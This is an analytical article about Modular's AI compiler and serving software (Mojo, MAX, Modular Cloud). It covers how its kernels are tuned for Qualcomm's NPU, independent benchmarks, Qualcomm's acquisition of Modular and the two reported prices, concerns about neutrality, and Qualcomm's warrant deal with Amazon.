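Modular is trying to reduce that work with its software. Chris Lattner and Tim Davis founded the company in 2022, after both worked on the TPU, Google's AI accelerator, according to *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*. Lattner had earlier created Swift, Apple's language for writing iPhone apps, and LLVM, a widely used set of parts for building compilers, as Tsai (2026) notes in *Mojo 1.0*.

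LLVM solved an older version of the same problem. If ten programming languages each needed a separate compiler for each of five kinds of chip, people would have to write 50 compilers. With LLVM, they write one translator from each language into a common form and one from that form to each chip, or 15 in all. Modular is trying to do something similar for AI models and accelerators.

Modular has three main products. Mojo is a programming language for writing kernels and other fast code. MAX compiles a whole AI model for a particular chip and then handles users' requests. Modular Cloud is a paid service that runs models on this software, so its customers don't have to manage hardware.

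Mojo looks like Python, the language most AI developers use. Modular first planned to make ordinary Python programs valid in Mojo, but by about August 2025 it no longer promised this (Willison (2026), in *Mojo is now open source*). ABI Research sees the market's reliance on Python as a possible barrier to Mojo. The barrier is lower for people who only want to run a model, because they can use MAX from Python and leave Mojo to kernel engineers.

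### From a model's description to an answer

A developer describes a model in Python or picks one that Modular has already prepared. One small step in the model might multiply the intermediate results for 512 tokens by a grid of weights, add a fixed number to each column and replace negative results with zero. MAX turns the description into a graph that lists these three operations and shows which ones need the results of others. The graph can be the same for every chip.

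MAX's graph compiler then merges operations where it can, which engineers call fusion. Suppose the step produces 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes for each token, or 4.2 megabytes in all. With three separate kernels, the first would write 4.2 megabytes to memory, and the other two would each read that much and write it back, for a total of 21 megabytes. A merged kernel finishes all three operations while the numbers are still inside the processor, so it writes only 4.2 megabytes. The CPU also starts one kernel instead of three.

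Next, the compiler chooses a kernel for each operation based on the chip and the size of the matrices. It translates these kernels using MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), the LLVM project's open-source framework for building compilers. An intermediate representation is a form of the program between the code people write and the instructions the chip runs. If a compiler translates straight to a low-level form, a matrix multiplication becomes many separate loads, multiplications and additions, and the compiler can no longer easily match them to the chip's special unit for matrix multiplication.

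MLIR lets a compiler translate a program into machine instructions in stages. "Multiply these matrices" can become "multiply these blocks", then "multiply these 32 pairs of numbers", and finally machine instructions. The compiler makes each improvement to the code at the stage where it is easiest. LLVM handles the last stage. According to *Modular and Qualcomm* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026), an engineering account from Modular's blog, Modular could use LLVM's existing translator for Hexagon processors for Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100.

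The finished program still has to reserve memory on the accelerator, copy the weights there and start the kernels. Modular's software uses one set of commands for this on every chip and converts them into the commands for that chip's driver.

MAX's serving software then assigns users' requests to the accelerator. When one request finishes, modern serving software fills its place with a new one at the next step. If two requests start together, and one needs 50 tokens and the other 500, waiting for both to finish would leave the first one's place empty for 450 steps. The software also stores each user's cache in small pages, so it doesn't have to reserve room for the longest possible conversation.

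### One matrix multiplication on two chips

The matrix multiplication in this example combines a 512 × 4,096 matrix A with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights, B. Each number in the result C is a sum of 4,096 products:

C[i, j] = A[i, 1] × B[1, j] + A[i, 2] × B[2, j] + … + A[i, 4096] × B[4096, j]

Calculating C takes 8.6 billion multiplications. If the chip fetched both numbers from its main memory for each one, it would read 34 gigabytes, although A and B together take up only 38 megabytes. Kernels avoid this by calculating C in square blocks, called tiles. A core copies the numbers it needs for one tile into a small, fast memory beside it and reuses each one many times. With 128 × 128 tiles, the cores read 268 megabytes in total. Doubling the tile width and height to 256 halves that to 134 megabytes.

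The best tile depends on the chip. Suppose a GPU has 128 cores with 100 kilobytes of fast memory each, and an NPU has 16 cores with 1,000 kilobytes each. These numbers are illustrative, though each of the four processors on a Cloud AI 100 Ultra card does have 16 cores. If a core works through A and B in slices 64 numbers deep, a 128 × 128 tile needs 98 kilobytes and a 256 × 256 tile needs 328 kilobytes. Only the smaller tile fits in a GPU core's fast memory, and there are 128 of them, one for each core. The NPU can use the larger tile, with two for each core.

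The GPU's tile size would still produce the right answer on the NPU, but this kernel would take about twice as long because it would read 268 megabytes instead of 134. At 137 gigabytes a second, a quarter of the Cloud AI 100 Ultra's bandwidth, that takes about 2 milliseconds instead of about 1.

The layout of the weights in memory also changes. A common layout stores a matrix row by row, so in B the number below the first one is 4,096 places later. The matrix unit in Qualcomm's NPU needs its data in packed blocks, a layout engineers call "crouton". If the blocks were 32 × 32, that number would be 32 places away.

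| Part of the kernel | On the GPU | On Qualcomm's NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, inputs and expected results | Same | Same |
| Tile size in this example | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 |
| Layout of the weights | Often row by row | Packed blocks for the matrix unit |
| Division of the work | Blocks of many small threads | Cores, each with a few threads |
| Copying data into fast memory | Partly automatic | The kernel orders each transfer |

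In Mojo, an engineer can write the tile size and layout as parameters, and the compiler produces a separate version of the kernel for each set of values. The compiler can optimize heavily because these values are set before the program runs. This approach is less convenient when the size of the data is known only at run time.

Sometimes the NPU needs a different kernel, not just different parameters. When it produces one token for one user, A has a single row, and packing data for the matrix unit takes more time than the unit saves. Reyes and colleagues therefore wrote a kernel that uses the NPU's vector unit and skips the packing. They use the matrix unit when A has more rows. One way to get more rows is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next three tokens and the large model checks them together, which gives A four rows.

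Modular's engineers write chip-specific kernels for the most compute-intensive operations, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens), and reuse code across chips where they can. NAND Research's *Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer* describes software that runs models on many chips without a rewrite for each accelerator. That is accurate for developers who use standard operations, but someone still has to write and tune the underlying kernels.

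### Modular's results on the Cloud AI 100

The Cloud AI 100 Ultra was the first NPU that Modular added to its software. The engineers started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Their first version was about 1.6 times slower than an existing PyTorch version. After roughly three weeks of work, it was 6.7 times as fast as the PyTorch one.

Customers would probably see smaller gains than this on current models. GPT-2 is so small that starting kernels and communicating with the driver take up much of the running time, and several of the team's improvements reduced those delays. Chipmakers also have little reason to tune their software for GPT-2.

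Gemma 4, a newer Google model, is a better test. The version with 31 billion weights needs about 60 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so the engineers split it among the card's four processors, which have 32 gigabytes each. Modular said its software ran the model at a speed "on par" with the card's existing software but did not publish the figures. If Modular is right, Qualcomm's customers would not run this model any faster by switching to its software, though they may save work when they add the next model.

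Modular's evidence for that saving is a second version of Gemma 4, which uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion weights for each token. The engineers got it running and tuned it in a couple of days. But Qualcomm's communication library limited how they could divide the model among the processors. The library sends every exchange through the server's CPU, so the team avoided one common method that might have been slow. A weakness in one chip's software can affect decisions about the whole model, even when the model's description is portable.

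The total time this work took is unclear. The same account gives "under six months" from the first Gemma 4 kernels to a working service, and "under a quarter" from a working Mojo compiler to that service. Qualcomm's engineers helped throughout. Most of the work probably happened before the purchase closed in July 2026, and some may have happened before the June agreement, so the companies could have done at least part of it without a merger.

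A small team at HTEC, an outside engineering company, added support for Google's TPU in a few months, according to Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026), which covers the company's August conference. This is some evidence that Modular's own staff don't have to do all the work of supporting a new chip. Modular also claimed to have cut the work of supporting new accelerators more than tenfold, but it did not describe the projects it was comparing.

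Modular Cloud's speed is better evidence of the company's work on GPUs. Modular reported that its service ranked at or near the top for speed on OpenRouter, which passes requests to competing AI services, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had found much the same. The AI company MiniMax runs its M3 model on Modular Cloud and processes billions of tokens a minute. These real workloads show that the software can handle heavy use. However, a service can also be fast because its operator gives each user more hardware, and in August Modular Cloud used only Nvidia and AMD GPUs in production.

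### The Oak Ridge study and other tests

The most detailed independent test is *Mojo* (Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The team wrote four scientific kernels in Mojo and ran the same code on two GPUs, Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300A. They compared it with versions in CUDA and in HIP, AMD's similar language. They ran each test at least 100 times and did not tune the GPU code further. In this table, 100% means Mojo was as fast as the chipmaker's own language.

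| Kernel | Main limit | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil (how heat or a substance spreads) | Memory | 82–87% | 100% |
| BabelStream: copying, adding and multiplying lists | Memory | 101–102% | 100% |
| BabelStream: dot product | Memory | 78% | 100% |
| miniBUDE (how molecules fit together) | Calculation | 59–82% | 38% |
| Hartree–Fock (electrons), up to 256 atoms | Calculation and shared updates | 233–252% | Under 1% |
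| Hartree–Fock, 1,024 atoms | Calculation and shared updates | Under 2% | No Mojo result |

Mojo did well on tasks limited by memory speed. It did worse on miniBUDE, partly because it lacked "fast math", an option that lets a compiler trade a little accuracy for speed. On AMD's GPU, though, Mojo was slower than the HIP version even when HIP didn't use fast math either.

The Hartree–Fock results are erratic. In this kernel, many threads add to the same numbers in memory and have to take turns. With 256 atoms, Mojo took 0.19 seconds on Nvidia's GPU, compared with 0.47 for CUDA. On AMD's GPU, it took 25 seconds, compared with 0.18 for HIP. Godoy and colleagues calculated an average score for each kernel and warned that the high Hartree–Fock score, 0.92, could mislead because Mojo's faster results on one chip offset its slower results on the other.

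The memory results are encouraging for AI because memory speed usually limits decode. Prefill depends more on calculation, and the study is a poor guide to it. AI chips have special units for matrix multiplication, but none of the four kernels is an ordinary matrix multiplication. The results are from 2025, before Mojo 1.0 and only months after Mojo gained support for AMD's GPU. Someone should repeat the study with the current version of Mojo and AI kernels.

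Newer research on other portable software gives some idea of what Mojo could achieve. *High-Performance Portable GPU Primitives for Arbitrary Types and Operators in Julia* (2026) found that kernels written in Julia, a language popular in scientific computing, could match Nvidia's own libraries on several basic operations. Portable code therefore doesn't have to be slower than the chipmaker's own, at least for simple operations on a chip that its developers know well. The paper's comparison for AMD was incomplete.

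### Tuning for each new chip

Someone still has to find the right settings for portable code. *Performance Analysis of Low-Order, GPU-accelerated Finite Element Kernels using Kokkos* (2026) tested one complex scientific kernel on GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, using Kokkos, a C++ library for portable code. The kernel ran at comparable speeds on all of them, but tile shape alone changed its speed by a factor of up to 5.5. The researchers had to find the best shape by hand.

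The best shape was much the same on every card tested. That should help when moving code between GPUs, but GPUs have similar designs, and moving to an NPU with separate memories and a packed data layout is a bigger change. Even similar chips can behave unexpectedly. In the same study, one code change had opposite effects on two GPUs from the same maker.

Computers can do much of the searching. If a kernel has 5 possible tile heights, 5 widths, 4 depths and 3 ways of overlapping data transfers with calculation, there are 300 combinations. Testing all of them for 10 matrix sizes at 10 seconds each takes a little over 8 hours. Modular has a tool for this called kbench, and its engineers also use AI agents to optimize kernels. But a search only covers designs that a person or an agent has thought of, so it would not have found the vector kernel for single tokens if nobody had written one.

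Engineers therefore get a model working on a new chip in two stages. They first get it to run correctly, which can take much less time with portable software, and then make it run fast enough for the chip to be worth buying. The second stage matters more to Qualcomm because it promotes the AI200 and AI250 on lower cost per token.

### CUDA, ROCm, Triton and vLLM

Modular competes with several kinds of software, most of which cover only some of the same layers. ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA and includes HIP. Triton is an open-source language, originally from OpenAI, in which engineers write kernels in terms of tiles and the compiler arranges the threads. vLLM is open-source serving software that began at the University of California, Berkeley.

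| Software | Layers covered | Chips | What the chipmaker still has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Kernel language, compiler and libraries | Nvidia | Nvidia provides everything |
| ROCm | Kernel language, compiler and libraries | AMD | AMD provides everything |
| Triton | Kernel language and compiler | Mainly Nvidia and AMD; others with extra work | Driver and a translator to its machine code |
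| vLLM | Serving | Many makers | Driver, compiler and fast kernels |
| Mojo and MAX | Kernel language, compiler, kernels and serving | Several makers | Driver, translator, communication library and help with tuning |

Customers can already run many models on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs by combining PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, which are free. Those projects also have far more users than Modular, so new models often work with them first. Triton is easier than Mojo for many kernels because it hides more of the chip's details, but that can be a disadvantage on unusual hardware, where an engineer may need to control the memory and the matrix unit directly.

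Modular's main advantage is that one team controls all the layers. If a model is slow, its engineers can change the serving software, how operations are merged and the kernel together, as they did for the Cloud AI 100. This helps less on Nvidia's GPUs because the existing software is very good. A company like Qualcomm benefits more, since it would otherwise have to connect its accelerators to several separate projects and keep up with changes in each. But no one product is likely to suit everyone. *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (2026) compared other portable GPU software and concluded that the best choice depends on the program.

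### Licenses and Qualcomm chips supported

Mojo became fully open source on August 18, 2026, a week after version 1.0. Its compiler and tools use the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Modular began accepting outside changes to the compiler with version 1.1 in September, according to Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026).

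Many parts of MAX, including its kernel library, are open source under Apache 2.0. On October 22, Modular published the rest, including the graph compiler and the code that connects MAX to each chip, under its own MAX License (Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone*). Companies can change this code and build commercial products with it for free. However, they may not create incompatible versions for particular hardware, according to OpenNET's *Релиз языка программирования Mojo 1.2 и публикация кода движка MAX Framework* (2026).

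For this reason, Modular calls MAX "source available" rather than open source. It says the rule prevents fragmentation, which is a reasonable concern because a common platform loses its value if every chipmaker ships a different version. Under the rule, a chipmaker unhappy with Modular's decisions could develop its own version of Mojo and the open kernels, but not of all of MAX.

By September 2026, Modular's software supported chips from six major hardware makers (안 (2026), in *퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대*). Support for Qualcomm's own chips was still at an early stage:

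| Qualcomm product | Last reported state of Modular's support |
|---|---|
| Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Ran Gemma 4 by August 2026 |
| AI200 | Ran GPT-2 by August 2026; tuning and larger models still to come |
| AI250 and AI300 | Planned |
| Snapdragon chips for PCs and other devices | Work had started by September 2026 |

Modular published two accounts on August 18 that don't quite agree about the Cloud AI 100. Reyes and colleagues wrote that the software was already producing tokens in Modular Cloud, but according to the conference summary, Qualcomm's accelerators would enter production there over the coming months. Both can be true if the first service was only a trial. It is also unclear whether the customers who began testing the AI200 at Cirrascale in November use Modular's software or Qualcomm's older tools.

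Snapdragon support matters most for Qualcomm's plan to cover everything from small devices to data centers. Snapdragon phone and PC chips also contain Hexagon NPUs, so some of the compiler work should carry over. The kernels will again need new settings, because a phone has much less memory, runs on a battery and usually serves one person at a time.

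## The Modular purchase, its price and the question of neutrality

While Modular was independent, a chipmaker could work with it without helping a competitor. Qualcomm acquired it on July 28, 2026, paying with shares worth about $3.1 billion that day. The deal raised the questions of why reports of the price differ by $800 million and whether other chipmakers can still trust the software.

### From signing to completion

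Qualcomm appears to have signed the agreement on Sunday, June 21, 2026, the event date that the financial data site Equibles lists for Qualcomm's regulatory filing. It announced the deal on June 24, a few hours before its investor day in New York. The press release gave no price, and RTTNews reported the deal that morning under the headline *Qualcomm To Buy Modular For Undisclosed Terms* (2026).

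Qualcomm expected to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026 and did so 37 days after signing, on July 28. *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA* (Peddie, 2026) gives July 29 as the closing date, but that is when Qualcomm announced the completion.

The Alphawave purchase took more than six months from firm offer to completion, and the first Autotalks bid failed after ten. In the United States, companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the antitrust authorities and wait 30 days, so the authorities probably did not open a longer investigation into Modular. Qualcomm and Modular sold different products, so the merger did not leave customers with fewer competing suppliers. But a merger can also harm competition if a supplier starts to favor its new owner over the owner's rivals, and Modular's users and partners worry about this.

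### Why reports give two prices

Qualcomm agreed to pay for Modular with up to 19.2 million of its shares. SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (2026) valued them at $3.92 billion, using the last closing price before the news. That works out to about $204 a share.

In its quarterly filing, Qualcomm valued the deal at about $3.1 billion, based on its share price on the day the deal closed. It had issued 18 million shares, which implies a price of about $172 per share.

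| | At announcement | At completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm shares | Up to 19.2 million | 18 million |
| Price per share | About $204 | About $172 |
| Total value | $3.92 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Multiple of Modular's earlier $1.6 billion valuation | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The lower share price accounts for about $575 million of the difference (18 million × $32). The other $245 million comes from issuing 1.2 million fewer shares (1.2 million × $204). Qualcomm has not explained why it issued fewer shares. "Up to" sets only a maximum, and some of the remaining shares may be for awards that employees receive later.

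Qualcomm issued slightly fewer shares than the maximum, so Modular's owners bore the loss when its share price fell. If the companies had agreed on a fixed dollar amount, Qualcomm would have had to issue more shares as the price dropped. Modular's owners had seemed to be ahead for a few hours, because Qualcomm's stock jumped 14% after trading closed on June 24. Qualcomm had also raised its forecasts that day, so the jump is weak evidence of what investors thought of Modular. By July 10, the share price was down to $189.16.

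The $3.9 billion figure better measures what Qualcomm was willing to pay when it signed, while $3.1 billion is closer to what Modular's owners received. The new shares increased Qualcomm's share count by about 1.7%.

Nine months before the announcement, investors had put $250 million into Modular at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*. Even at the lower price, Qualcomm paid nearly twice that valuation. A funding round sets the price of a small stake, and buyers generally pay more for control, so the difference doesn't prove that Qualcomm overpaid. Modular's revenue would allow a better comparison, but Qualcomm did not publish it. Modular had roughly 150 employees, according to NAND Research, so the lower price comes to about $21 million per employee. As with Alphawave, Qualcomm was probably paying mostly for engineers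 and what it expected them to build.

### Shares that executives have to earn

Of the 18 million shares, 4 million went to certain Modular executives on the condition that they stay for four years. These shares were worth about $700 million at closing, or more than a fifth of the total. The condition runs until July 2030, about ten months after the end of fiscal 2029, the year for which Qualcomm has set its main data-center targets. Qualcomm does not name the executives or say whether they earn the shares gradually or all at once.

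Qualcomm will count part of the $700 million as pay and the rest as part of the purchase price, but it had not disclosed the split as of July. It counted 39% of a similar block of shares for Alphawave's executives as pay. At the same rate, about $275 million of the Modular shares would be pay, or roughly $69 million a year. The purchase price in Qualcomm's accounts would then be around $2.8 billion, so later reports may give a third price.

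The deal also includes $300 million for Modular's employees, according to *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*. That would average $2 million each for 150 people, though an equal split is unlikely. Qualcomm's filing does not mention this money, so the conditions for receiving it are unclear, as is whether it overlaps with the executives' shares. If employees have to stay for several years to receive it, the money would address the risk of departures that Qualcomm reportedly faced with Nuvia's engineers. It could also help retain the people who write and tune kernels, many of whom are probably not executives.

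The payment also changed the executives' incentives. They used to own part of a company that became more valuable as it supported more chips, and they now hold shares in Qualcomm, which makes some of those chips. They still have reason to support Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but only as far as doing so benefits Qualcomm as a whole.

### What Qualcomm wanted from Modular

In its June announcement, Qualcomm (2026) described the purchase as a way to offer a "silicon-agnostic compute layer across devices, edge and data centers", meaning software that does not depend on a particular chip. For example, a manufacturer might use a small model in its factory cameras to spot damaged parts and a larger one in a data center to work out the cause. Today its engineers might need separate tools for the cameras and the servers. With a shared layer, they could write and debug a new operation once and use it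 in both models, though they would still have to tune it separately for each chip.

Qualcomm's other main reason was "optimal day-zero performance", which means its new chips should run models well from the day they launch. Suppose a new accelerator could eventually produce tokens for 30% less than a GPU, but its software reaches only 60% of full speed in the first months. Each token would then cost about 17% more than on the GPU (0.7 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.17). A customer who tests the accelerator during those months may not come back when the software improves. Qualcomm plans to release a new generation about once a year, so a six-month software delay would take up half of each generation's time as the newest product.

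The AI200 is the first real test, but the AI250 will be a fairer one because Modular's engineers can work on it long before it goes on sale.

Chief executive Cristiano Amon said in the same announcement that he expects AI systems to combine chips from several vendors, and customers to want software that runs on all of them. For example, an operator might use Nvidia's GPUs for prefill and Qualcomm's accelerators for decode. The two would have to exchange each user's cache in a format both can use, which is easier if they run the same software. To sell its own chips for such a system, Qualcomm would need Modular's software to work well on Nvidia's chips too.

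Qualcomm has a commercial reason to keep Modular neutral. Most potential customers already own Nvidia GPUs, and few would rewrite their code for an accelerator they have never used. But if they first adopt Mojo and MAX on those GPUs, they can later try a Qualcomm accelerator with much less rewriting. Peddie argues that Qualcomm gave up little by making Mojo free, because it was never going to earn much from compiler licenses.

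### The new jobs of Lattner and Davis

Chris Lattner, Modular's chief executive, became Qualcomm's executive vice president of Advanced AI Software and Platforms. According to Modular, Tim Davis, its president, became senior vice president and general manager of Modular. Going by the titles, Davis runs Modular day to day, while Lattner has a wider role in Qualcomm's AI software.

On September 23, Lattner appeared at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii for the first time as one of its executives. 안 reports that he criticized how each hardware team in the industry had to build its own software from scratch. He also said developers should be free to choose the best hardware for each use. This was an unusual message for a Qualcomm product event, though he also announced that Modular's software would come to Snapdragon.

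Lattner's two responsibilities can conflict. If Qualcomm's next accelerator and a new AMD GPU launch in the same month and both need his best kernel engineers, he has to choose between them. When Modular was independent, he could have chosen the chip with more users.

### What developers fear

On Modular's forum, one developer wrote that the sale would not ease fears of a "rug-pull", in which a company attracts users with promises and later breaks them. Modular had sold itself before Mojo reached version 1.0. The developer trusted Lattner but pointed out that Qualcomm "is not beholden to the promises Chris made". Learning a language and writing libraries for it can take years, so a developer has to consider what Qualcomm might do long after the executives' four-year condition ends.

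Another user replied that a language needs money and partners, and that Meta had supported successful open projects such as PyTorch. The first developer answered that PyTorch now belongs to an independent foundation, and asked for the same arrangement for Mojo. The developer's argument seems stronger, because PyTorch's history shows that a large company can start such a project and still give up control of it. But the other user was right that a language needs money. Modular had depended on investors, who would have wanted to sell at some point, possibly to a chipmaker with less interest in portable software.

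Qualcomm's record on open source was another concern. Kausch wrote in *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?* that the company "hasn't had a pro open-source image so far" and that Linux support for its laptop chips was still immature. Lattner partly conceded this when he said the purchase would begin "a new era in open software development for Qualcomm", as quoted in Tsai's *Qualcomm Acquiring Modular* (2026).

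Only some forum users expressed these views, and others there welcomed the deal because it could bring Mojo to more kinds of chips. But industry analysts shared the concern. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* quotes one who said it would be "key" for Modular to keep working across platforms, even though its owner sells inference chips.

### What rival chipmakers have to lose

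A competitor such as AMD has more at stake than a developer does. To have Modular's software ready when a new GPU launches, AMD would have to share technical details months in advance with engineers who now work for Qualcomm. Companies often handle this by keeping one team's information from another, but Qualcomm did not describe any such arrangement when it announced the closing, and Lattner's job appears to cover both sides of any such separation.

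As with Arduino, Qualcomm could also favor its own chips without breaking a promise. Suppose Modular's software reaches 90% of the best possible speed on both AMD's and Qualcomm's accelerators. If its engineers then spend most of their time on Qualcomm's chips, the software might reach 95% on those but only 80% on AMD's newest chip at launch. Modular would still support AMD, but a customer would need 12.5% more of the new AMD chips to do the same work than if the software had reached 90%. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Modular had neglected AMD's chip or the chip was harder to tune.

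Modular Cloud gives Qualcomm another way to favor its own products. Customers of Modular Cloud's shared service pay by the token, and Modular decides which chips to use. Modular could move their requests from Nvidia's GPUs to Qualcomm's accelerators without asking them to change anything. If the price and speed stayed the same, customers would have no reason to object, but Nvidia would lose orders. Any cloud company with its own chips can do this, and Amazon and Google already do.

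Open-source licenses protect rivals from some of this, since AMD can adapt Mojo and Modular's kernels for its own GPUs. The Apache 2.0 license is irrevocable as long as users follow its terms, so Qualcomm cannot take back versions already public. The license also covers patents, as Peddie notes. This should keep Qualcomm from releasing Mojo code and then charging people to use patents the code relies on, which was one of the worries raised on the forum.

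The protection is weaker for future versions, which Qualcomm could release on different terms, and for the parts of MAX under the stricter MAX License.

### The license before the purchase

Modular's license terms varied by chip even when the company was independent. Under its 2025 terms, companies could use Mojo and MAX commercially for free on any number of CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, but on no more than eight other accelerators. A startup with 16 AMD GPUs therefore needed an agreement with Modular.

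In May 2026, a user was still asking Modular about this limit for AMD and Apple chips in *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification*. Modular was presumably trying to earn money from chipmakers that needed its help, and Nvidia needed it least. The license gave customers a small incentive to stay with Nvidia.

In August, three weeks after the purchase closed, Modular removed the device limits for every maker's chips. Qualcomm benefits because the old limit would also have applied to its own accelerators, but it could have exempted only those and kept charging AMD's customers. Dropping the limits for everyone is the clearest evidence so far that Qualcomm meant what it said about neutrality.

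### What has happened since July

When it completed the deal, Qualcomm (2026) said that Modular would remain committed to an open ecosystem and that Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud would keep their names and receive more investment. In August, Modular added that it would keep optimizing its software for hardware "that competes directly with Qualcomm Technologies' platforms". This goes further than Arduino's promise to keep supporting other companies' chips, because it also covers performance.

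| Promise | Situation by late fall 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make Mojo open source in 2026 | Done on August 18 |
| Keep Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud as products and brands | All three continue |
| Keep optimizing for competitors' chips | New speed improvements for Nvidia and AMD GPUs in October |
| Open more of MAX | Full source code published October 22, with some limits on its use |
| Start an alliance with other companies | Planned, but not yet launched in October |

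Modular has kept up a steady pace of releases. Mojo reached version 1.0 on August 11, two weeks after the closing, and Modular guaranteed that later updates would not break existing code. Modular had planned to accept outside changes to the compiler by the end of the year and began in September. The October releases, Mojo 1.2 and MAX 26.7, brought large speed improvements for models on Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355 GPUs, according to OpenNET, so the Qualcomm subsidiary was still improving performance on competitors' chips three months after the purchase.

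Qualcomm deserves only part of the credit for open-sourcing Mojo. As Peddie points out, Modular had been publishing parts of its software since 2024 and had promised to open-source the compiler before Qualcomm was involved. Qualcomm let that plan go ahead, which at least shows that it did not buy Modular to keep the technology for itself.

AMD took part in Modular's August conference. NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) called this a key detail because AMD competes with Qualcomm in PC and data-center processors. NAND Research discloses that it works with technology companies, possibly including some in the article. AMD has a reason to cooperate because it shares Qualcomm's interest in weakening CUDA. But taking part in a conference takes little commitment, and AMD would show more by assigning its own engineers to MAX or giving Modular early access to its next GPU.

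Smaller chipmakers have more to gain because few can afford to build a complete software stack. The chief executive of d-Matrix, a startup that makes AI accelerators, described its partnership with Modular as a "natural fit" in the August announcement. ServeTheHome had recently worked with an accelerator card from the Chinese company Houmo and thought its developers needed something like Modular's platform. A startup in that position may accept some dependence on Qualcomm because its alternative is software that hardly anyone uses.

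Modular's best-known customer is still MiniMax. The relationship has continued under Qualcomm, and this fall Modular offered MiniMax's new M3.1 Flash model from its release day. One large customer is limited evidence, and NAND Research considers Modular's record in production thin apart from such showcase customers. Lost customers would be harder to notice, because companies rarely announce that they have stopped using a software product.

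It is also too early to judge whether Modular's staff will stay. Only four months had passed by early December, and the executives have strong financial reasons not to leave. One person to watch is Mostafa Hagog, an engineering leader at Modular. According to Peddie, he previously ran the Nvidia teams behind two of CUDA's most important libraries. Few people have that experience, and Qualcomm's competitors would presumably like to hire them.

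Qualcomm has had little reason so far to favor its own accelerators, because it has hardly any on the market and loses almost no sales by supporting Nvidia and AMD. The conflict of interest will become more serious when Qualcomm has to sell billions of dollars' worth of accelerators a year. One test will be whether Modular's software supports the next AMD and Nvidia GPUs as well as it supports the AI250, and as soon after launch.

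### Who should control the platform

Peddie asks why Qualcomm did not hand the software to Khronos, an industry group that manages shared standards for graphics and computing. An independent body could keep Qualcomm from changing the rules later, and rivals might then contribute more. In its August post on open-sourcing Mojo, Modular argued that small design teams create better languages than committees. The argument has some merit, since committees can be slow and AI hardware changes every year. But a foundation could own the name and set the licensing rules while the same small team designs the language.

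Modular is instead planning an alliance program for chipmakers, model developers, cloud companies and data-center operators. In October it said the program would start within a few months. Partners are to have a "direct role" in adapting MAX to their hardware and help shape the platform's future. The alliance could do much of what a foundation would if AMD and other rivals get votes on licensing and technical decisions, but Qualcomm will still have the final say if they can only give advice.

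## The Amazon and SpaceX agreements

Qualcomm's largest known data-center agreement is with Amazon, which may not need Modular's software because it has its own. Qualcomm (2026) announced the agreement on September 8, 2026, six weeks after it acquired Modular. Amazon could eventually spend tens of billions of dollars under the agreement, but it is unclear how much Amazon has promised to spend. In November, Qualcomm also agreed to supply SpaceX with chips and software for a ground-based mobile network.

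### What Amazon and Qualcomm agreed to do

Qualcomm and Amazon plan to develop several generations of "customized silicon" for inference in Amazon's data centers. They will also work on optical links that carry up to 1.6 terabits a second, and on later generations of those links. The announcement does not specify a chip, price or delivery date.

Qualcomm, in turn, will make more use of Amazon's cloud to design its chips. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip's circuits and simulate them before manufacturing. Qualcomm plans to use Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers AI models from several developers, for some of this work. A model could, for example, write tests for a new circuit or search simulation records for the cause of a failure. Qualcomm hopes to shorten its design cycles but did not say by how much. Its payments to Amazon for this service offset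 some of what it earns from selling chips to Amazon.

### The $60 billion and the $4 billion

Press reports give two very different sums for the deal, both based on a warrant that Qualcomm issued to an Amazon affiliate. A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. According to TMTPost's *高通将向亚马逊发行至多2500万股股票的认股权证*, a summary of Qualcomm's securities filing, Amazon may buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each until September 3, 2036. Buying all of them would cost $4.03 billion.

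Most of these rights vest, or become usable, in stages as the companies sign certain agreements and Amazon places binding orders and buys products. Sidley (2026), the law firm that advised Qualcomm on the warrant, describes the same conditions. Payments of up to $60 billion count toward vesting. Rights to 3.75 million shares, or 15% of the total, vested immediately because Amazon had made initial purchase commitments.

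| Item | What it means | Is it a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | The most spending that counts toward the warrant | No, it is a ceiling |
| Initial purchases | What Amazon promised to buy at the start | Yes, but the amount is unclear |
| $4.03 billion | What Amazon would pay for all 25 million shares | No, Amazon can choose not to buy |
| 3.75 million shares | The part of the warrant that Amazon can already use | Yes, Qualcomm must honor it |

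Lilly (2026) wrote in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips* that Amazon "commits up to $60 billion" through 2036, which makes the ceiling sound like a promise. The 15% that vested at the start also does not show that Amazon promised 15% of that amount, because vesting may not be proportional to spending.

OODA Loop's *Qualcomm issues Amazon warrants to acquire $4 billion worth of chipmaker’s stock* calls the $4 billion a "total investment". Amazon did not have to invest anything to receive the warrant, and it may never pay the $4 billion, because the terms allow a cashless exercise. If the whole warrant had vested and Qualcomm's shares traded at $200, Amazon's gain would be $38.74 a share, or $969 million in all. Amazon could take that gain as about 4.8 million shares instead of paying $4.03 billion for all 25 million.

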